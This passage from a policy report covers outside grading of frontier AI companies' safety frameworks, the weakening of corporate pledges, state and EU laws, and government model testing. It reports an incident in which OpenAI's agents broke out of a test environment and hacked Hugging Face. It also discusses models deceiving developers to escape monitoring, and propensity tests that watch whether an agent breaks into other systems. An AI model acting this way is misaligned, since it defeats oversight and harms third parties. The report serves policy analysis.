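A company can also report on a threshold quickly when it wants to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious rule, like the stricter of the two that Alder might have chosen. OpenAI's framework committed it to "halt further development" at the Critical level, so anyone could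 then ask whether it had halted. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not described its tests in detail or specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need, so outsiders did not know in advance what would lead OpenAI to its conclusion.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

Non-profits and academics already assess developers' commitments, but each group has had to write its own criteria. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100 per cent for an exemplary answer. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will". The criteria fall under four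 equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

The scores are low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and Cohere, in last place, 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent. None of the twelve got more than 10 per cent for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse. Alder's 5 per cent limit on useful answers to forbidden requests would have put it well ahead of the industry on this criterion.

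Which company ranks first depends on how the categories are weighted. Anthropic scores much higher than OpenAI on governance (49 per cent to 35) but lower on risk analysis (21 per cent to 28). If risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would lead by about 32.2 per cent to 31.6.

SaferAI's method also has a larger weakness, which its researchers acknowledge. They score what a company has written, not whether its commitments are adequate or whether it keeps them. A company can score well for a clear threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

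The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The non-profit, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in up to six domains, including current harms and governance. The index has 37 indicators, which the experts could weigh as they liked. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the index's table, and 2.3 would be a C+. One passage in the index does give OpenAI a C+.

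Some of the indicators are open to objection. Companies get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute promoted. A company could disagree with that statement and still test its models carefully.

It is hard to tell how closely the graders agree. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so if all seven experts graded a domain, an average of 2.0 could mean seven Cs, or three As, a C and three Fs. At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show how often people scoring separately would have agreed.

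Comparing the two studies gives some idea. Five companies have a framework that both groups graded.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. This agreement means less than it would between independent ratings, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this domain. The two organisations also graded different versions of some frameworks, including Anthropic's. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5 per cent, partly because it also counts work such as safety research. Ratings of the same company can evidently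 differ considerably when the criteria differ.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* graded companies' conduct rather than their frameworks. It covers promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. There was no official mechanism for monitoring these promises. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged about 41 per cent.

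The Forum had published technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with such promises, so this could be evidence that guidance works. But its members are also among the richest developers, and they signed in the first round, which gave them more time. Inflection, which also signed in the first round but isn't a member, scored no higher than 60 per cent. That is consistent with membership helping, but one company isn't enough to separate the effect of guidance from that of money.

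### Missing frameworks and a vanishing threshold

The simplest promise to check is that signatories would publish a framework by February 2025. A month after the deadline, METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had at least eleven entries. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that still had none when they wrote, including Mistral and Z.ai. IBM and Samsung are neither among these six nor among the twelve companies the researchers graded, so even checking whether a company has published a framework seems to require a criterion for what counts as one.

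The criterion and the evidence are otherwise about as clear as they can be, but the six companies have faced few consequences. Z.ai defers to Chinese government guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Mistral's leadership tends to play down frontier risk. Neither attitude explains why a company would promise to publish a framework and then fail to.

xAI's case is more complicated. It published a draft with specific capability thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it issued a final version without them. Stelling and colleagues, who describe this sequence, found no clear justification for the changes. They add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. xAI could say that a draft is not a promise. But the draft was all it had to show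 when the deadline came, so it can hardly claim both that it met the deadline and that the thresholds didn't count.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had published no safety report for the model. A first report appeared almost a month after the release, and detailed test results took longer. In an open letter in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the 2024 commitments, as Nolan (2025) describes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, makes the same case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

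Google first answered that the March version was an experimental release and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In August it said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. It also said it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release.

The critics have the better of this argument, but the wording of the promise gave Google room. Signatories undertook to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, without saying how soon. They didn't define a release either. Millions of people could use the "experimental" model, so a report that came weeks later was no help to anyone deciding whether it was safe to use. An institute could settle the point for future cases with one sentence of guidance: *publish the safety report no later than the day the public can first use the model,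 whatever the developer calls the release.*

Google has since clarified when it tests a model, but not when it reports the results. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as release to a small group of trusted testers.

Compliance was also judged haphazardly. Journalists noticed the missing report, and politicians and campaigners complained about it months later. UK AISI knew when it had received the model, but an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has good reason to leave complaints to others.

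### Promises that companies revised

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic turned the safeguards it considers necessary into recommendations for the whole industry and said it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

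In its defence, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused and the others did not, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this situation has not yet arisen. The company also added regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as an increase in transparency.

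Critics accept the last point more readily than the rest. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's old promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would have applied when competitors were pressing ahead, which they nearly always are, though Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good. The revision also fits badly with the joint commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which make no exception for what rivals do. If Anthropic continued with a model because its rivals were continuing, even though it couldn't keep the model's risks below its threshold, it would be following its own policy but breaking its Seoul commitment.

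OpenAI and Google have made smaller retreats. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk under its framework. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Google loosened some of its definitions that September, but Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" them to pick out the most critical threats. The next version of its framework was stricter in some ways. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the company now tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher standard of security against misuse.

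Readers therefore need a way to tell whether a revision is a retreat. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, and Stelling and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. An institute could go further and ask any company that revises its framework to list every promise it has removed or weakened, give the reasons, and say whether any model it has already trained would have crossed the old threshold. The institute could also ask the company to keep applying the old rule to any such model. Following this advice would have required xAI to tell readers that Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds the company was deleting.

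No guideline can stop a company from openly lowering its standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative. The best evidence is the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

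### Whether an institute should grade, set the yardstick or accredit

An institute could grade the companies itself, publish only the yardstick, or accredit other organisations to do the grading.

The best argument for official grades is that a government institute that has worked with a company's engineers may know more than outside graders. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it or assess how well they protect their models' weights. But a company that received a D from a government institute could withdraw its cooperation. The institute would then lose access for tests that few others can run, in exchange for issuing grades, which several non-profits already do.

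Government institutes also have conflicts of interest. The American centre is supposed to promote American AI, so if it failed Z.ai, many people would assume trade policy was behind the grade. A poor grade for Anthropic during its legal fight with the administration would have looked like revenge. The British government has signed partnership agreements with some of the companies that UK AISI would have to grade. Non-profits have conflicts of interest too, as SaferAI's work for G42 shows, but readers can compare several of them, and none represents a government.

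Official grades would also have legal effects that a non-profit's opinion mostly lacks. Customers or shareholders suing a company could cite a government finding that it had broken a commitment. Company lawyers would expect this and advise their clients to promise and disclose less. A company with a bad grade might also sue the institute for regulating without authority.

A good grade might do even more harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores "are not certifications" of how safely a particular model performs. Many customers would still treat an A from a government as a certification. If the model later helped someone attack a hospital, the developer would point to the grade, and officials would be tempted to defend it.

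If the institute published only the grading criteria, it would avoid most of these problems, because it would not need access to confidential information or have to name any company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a possible starting point. It describes what the published frameworks have in common, including when companies run evaluations and how they provide for accountability, but does not grade them. An institute could add criteria for judging each element. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and others could then use the same criteria, and readers could see whether a difference in grades came from the company or the grader. But these graders would still see only what companies choose to publish.

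Accredited graders could see more because developers would give them confidential evidence. The institute would set rules on the graders' competence and independence and inspect their work. NIST already does something similar in other fields, where it accredits testing laboratories without certifying the products they test.

Anthropic's policy contains a usable first draft of the rules on independence. An outside reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewer's staff on the review must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewer may publish its criticisms as long as it protects confidential information. Anthropic requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when its oversight trust asks for one.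 Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not assess whether the outcome was safe.

But Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, with the approval of that trust, and it says there are no well-established organisations for this work. If developers choose and pay the graders, the graders have a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think payments from developers limit the independence of outside testing. An institute could instead assign the graders and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to. Developers would have to agree to this, and they may prefer a reviewer they know.

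Publishing the criteria for judging commitments is the best first step, because an institute could do it with its current staff. Accrediting reviewers makes sense once there are enough qualified ones that a lenient reviewer risks losing work. Grading should stay outside government, at least while the institutes depend on the companies for access to their models. An institute could still publish plain facts about every company that signed the 2024 commitments, such as the date of its current framework, the tests it names and the number of days between each model's release and its safety report.

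## How voluntary guidance can acquire legal or commercial force

Alder, the invented developer, can legally ignore an institute's guideline, but it may still lose a lawsuit or a government contract for doing so if a court or a customer has adopted the guideline. This has long happened in other industries. For frontier AI, most of the ways guidance can gain this force date from 2025 or 2026, and courts have barely tested them.

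### State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California made safety frameworks a legal requirement in September 2025. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on.

The full duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessors, and national and international standards.

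Alder can address NIST's guidance under the item on standards, but it could satisfy the law by writing that it had read NIST's draft on uplift and preferred its own method. If Alder instead writes that it will run its trials by NIST's method, it must do so, because a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also settles some disputes that the voluntary system left open, such as the one over Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must now publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments by the day it makes a new frontier model available to others. The exception for access granted mainly to develop or evaluate the model would hardly cover a release to millions of ordinary users, even one the company called experimental. A company that materially changes its framework, as xAI did when it deleted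 its thresholds, must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to convince anyone.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Alder skipped its human trial and then announced that it had followed its framework, both the omission and the false statement would break the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, but the staff who assess such risks may report violations to that office, and the company may not punish them for it.

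New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

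| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
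| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent. The American penalties will mostly work through publicity.

Both states have also created a direct way for federal guidance to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. The document must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. Until it withdraws that declaration, following the document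 counts as complying with state law, and failing to follow it is a violation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same mechanism, but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

The October 2026 guidance on control incidents is the obvious candidate for designation under SB 53, but it probably wouldn't qualify as it stands. It leaves each organisation to set its own criteria, whereas SB 53 defines the incidents and sets a reporting deadline. California does not appear to have designated any document so far. A developer would have little reason to choose federal guidance stricter than the state's rules unless one report could satisfy several governments.

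Illinois became the third state with such a law in mid-2026. Its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard.

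The federal government could still undo state AI laws that include an option to follow federal guidance. In December 2025 Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. KPMG (2026) says it is unclear whether the option would protect the state laws from such a challenge.

### The first enforcement

The first big test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, exposed a gap. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

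The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The voluntary federal guidance of October is broader on this point and would treat the hack as a control incident.

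The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

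Deception and public nuisance are much older legal grounds than SB 53. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December, and no penalty under SB 53 itself appears to have followed. The deception claim could matter a great deal for voluntary commitments, because a company with no duty to discuss safety can still break the law by saying something misleading about it. Federal law also forbids deceptive business practices. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

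### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with binding obligations in the AI Act. The Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It contains little detail on how to do this. The code provides that detail, and a signatory can cite it as evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

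OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet all its obligations under the AI Act, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

Under the safety chapter, signatories write a framework, give the AI Office a report on each model, and usually bring in independent evaluators. They must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art. An institute's guideline is a natural reference for what counts as state of the art, so a document from NIST or UK AISI could influence a European investigation even if no European law mentions it.

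The code gives less protection than a formal standard would. Once Europe's standards bodies have written a harmonised standard and the Commission has accepted it, a developer that follows the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A signatory of the code gets a recognised way to show that it complies, but not that presumption.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office by investigating models and ordering changes. If a developer under scrutiny offers to take measures, the Commission may make that commitment binding by formal decision. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to know how firmly the office will use them.

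### What government buyers can demand

A government can refuse to buy from a company that ignores its advice. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI that agencies buy. The agreement places no duty on AI developers. However, a contracting officer could require bidders to report their results by a method NIST recommends. A developer could decline to bid, but if it won the contract, it would have to do what it promised.

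Voluntary cybersecurity guidance has become enforceable through government contracts. NIST's SP 800-171 is advice on protecting sensitive government information, and the Defense Department writes it into contracts. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for following it, but an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. NIST had no power to fine MORSECORP, but the contract gave the government grounds to sue. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims for payment.

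No comparable case about frontier model testing seems to exist yet. California has set up a certification scheme for AI companies that sell to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites it as an example of how a standard for one purpose can set expectations across a market. The effect depends on how much a developer needs the government's business. A start-up that depends on federal contracts can hardly refuse to meet the government's standards, while a company with a billion consumers could give up those contracts.

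### Courts and insurers

In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts consider industry practice but don't treat it as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because radios were cheap and the whole industry might have been careless.

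Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later reasoned that a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If a second safeguard test would have cost Alder $200,000 and reduced the chance of a $100 million loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would have reduced the expected loss by $500,000. That is more than the cost of the test, so on this reasoning Alder should have run it.

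Published guidance would help the victim's lawyers show that Alder knew about the danger and that the precaution was practical. If Alder had followed the guidance, it could cite it in its defence. Neither argument would be conclusive. The victim would still have to prove that the missing test would have prevented the harm, and Alder would blame the criminal who misused its model. SB 53 would not protect Alder from the claim, because it leaves duties under other laws in place.

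Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" once most of an industry joins them. This is a prediction. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case about harm from a frontier model on the basis of an institute's guidance.

Some US states have given voluntary guidance legal force by statute, without waiting for court rulings. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. Texas' AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through internal review and substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI. Neither law penalises businesses for choosing another method.

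Insurers can also give voluntary guidance commercial force through prices and exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A developer that wants cover may therefore have to show an insurer how it tests its models. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, which draws on NIST's framework. This could work well for common and fairly small losses. But insurers have almost no data to price a pandemic, and a developer that could go bankrupt from such a disaster has little reason to insure against the full cost.

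### The export controls of June 2026

The US government also showed in 2026 that it could restrict access to a model without any testing law. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of models with advanced cyber capabilities and ruled out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

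Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had shut off both models for all customers.

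The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. An American company, identified as Amazon in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the danger, and that the weaknesses it understood to be at issue were minor and common to other models.

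Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by exempting certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, he lifted them for both models after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

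Their legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule that lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. It had often used such private letters for chip exports, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant the power that Lutnick's letter already relied on. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the courts may have nothing left to decide now that the government has retreated.

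### Whether a developer can refuse a voluntary test

Critics of the word "voluntary" can cite this episode to argue that developers no longer have a free choice. The department that sent the letter also houses CAISI, which tests models for the government. Axios reports that CAISI's director was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with allies abroad. It says the controls were "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could extend to other companies.

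If Alder earns $10 million a day from a model, an 18-day shutdown would cost it $180 million. If a voluntary test costs $1 million in delay and staff time, taking the test is cheaper if refusing would raise the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Alder's managers can make this calculation without any threat from officials.

Another developer's behaviour fits the argument. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". The company may have thought the precaution sensible, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best products for two weeks.

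The counterargument is that the testing scheme itself carries no penalty. Export law predates the scheme and would apply equally to a company that had taken every test. The published reasons for the order concern a way around the safeguards, not a refusal to be tested. Anthropic had cooperated with the American institute since 2024, so cooperation evidently gives no immunity. If companies face the same risk of such an order whether or not they cooperate, that risk gives them no reason to cooperate.

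This reply is correct about the law but too optimistic about the incentives. The government never published the order or the conditions for lifting it, so a developer can't know whether refusal would count against it, and a cautious one will assume that it would. The Department of War had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the company was being singled out. So although the scheme's terms are voluntary, a large American developer must also consider how the government might react to a refusal. Smaller developers, whose models officials have less reason to fear, remain much freer to refuse.

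Clear rules could make developers freer to choose whether to follow voluntary guidance. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to more private orders of this kind.

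### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Some legislators want to replace the informal pressure with law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. Developers that released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year after the bill was introduced, testing was still voluntary.

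In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to two senior officials after the reports of agents escaping from their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The senators want CAISSI to lead work on "technically grounded and measurable standards" that also cover the security of test environments. They also want CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy to become federal testing sites, with universities and other qualified evaluators allowed to take part. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, presents this as a call to mandate standards and testing. However, developers would be obliged to submit models for testing only if Congress or an agency with the necessary powers required it.

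California may go further sooner. Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. One, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53, and another, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which could eventually limit the speed of progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Lawmakers also want to station independent auditors inside the leading companies, according to *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

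The main argument for keeping guidance optional is that the technology changes quickly. A law that named a benchmark could require companies to keep running it long after every model got full marks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that for this reason mandated transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules.

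Making the guidance mandatory could also make it worse. Companies that now tell NIST's staff about their failed tests might send lawyers instead, and they would lobby much harder over each draft. An institute that had to approve every model would need far more staff than CAISI has. Without them, developers would have to wait for approval while competitors abroad released their models.

These are good reasons to leave test methods to guidance, but weaker reasons to let a developer decide whether anyone tests its model, because the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to refuse. A law could require large developers to give qualified testers access and to publish which method they used, while NIST could still revise the recommended method every few months. Alder could then deviate from the guideline if it had a better idea, but it would have to explain why in public.

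## What the institutes' evaluations test and what they have found

Frontier developers have let government testers examine dozens of their models, although no American or British law required it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and had mostly shared the results with government and the companies. Most of what the two institutes have published about named models in 2026 concerns cyberattacks.

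### Four kinds of evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation measures abilities that might let a model cause serious harm. For example, it may test whether the model can take over a practice network. Testers usually want the developer's safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide the ability.

In a safeguard evaluation, such as the specialists' attempt to get around Alder's filter, the safeguards have to be on and set as they would be for customers.

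In a propensity evaluation, testers look at what a model tends to do without being asked. They might ask an agent to fix a program and watch whether it breaks into another system to finish faster. The test has to offer an opportunity for the bad behaviour without suggesting it.

The American centre also compares foreign models with domestic ones, as its official tasks require. It gives Chinese and American models the same problems and estimates how many months apart they are in capability. UK AISI makes a similar comparison between open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and closed ones.

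A model can have reassuring results on one evaluation and worrying results on another, even when both are of the same kind. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The exploit tasks didn't state any malicious intent, and a sensible attacker wouldn't state it either.

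### How a test before release runs

A pre-deployment evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute was to receive their major new models before and after release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly.

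Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST said that these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST presented the 2024 agreements as research on safety, and the 2026 ones as a way to understand risks to national security and the state of international competition. The newer agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST did not mention a minimum period of access, a duty to act on the results or a promise to publish them in either announcement.

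The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may be unfinished because the company often keeps training or adjusting the model until launch. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI also tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet.

The developer decides how long testers have with a model before its launch. Testers can take longer with a model that anyone can download, but they still have reason to hurry. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after its release.

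The testers spend part of this time on elicitation. For example, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt from Z.ai because the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. They also need a baseline. For its largest cyber tests, UK AISI estimates how long a human expert would take, while CAISI mostly compares a model with earlier ones.

Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond under its own framework. Whether to tell the public anything is a separate decision.

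### The first joint tests

The American and British institutes published the results of their first joint pre-deployment test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and of a second in December, on OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development.

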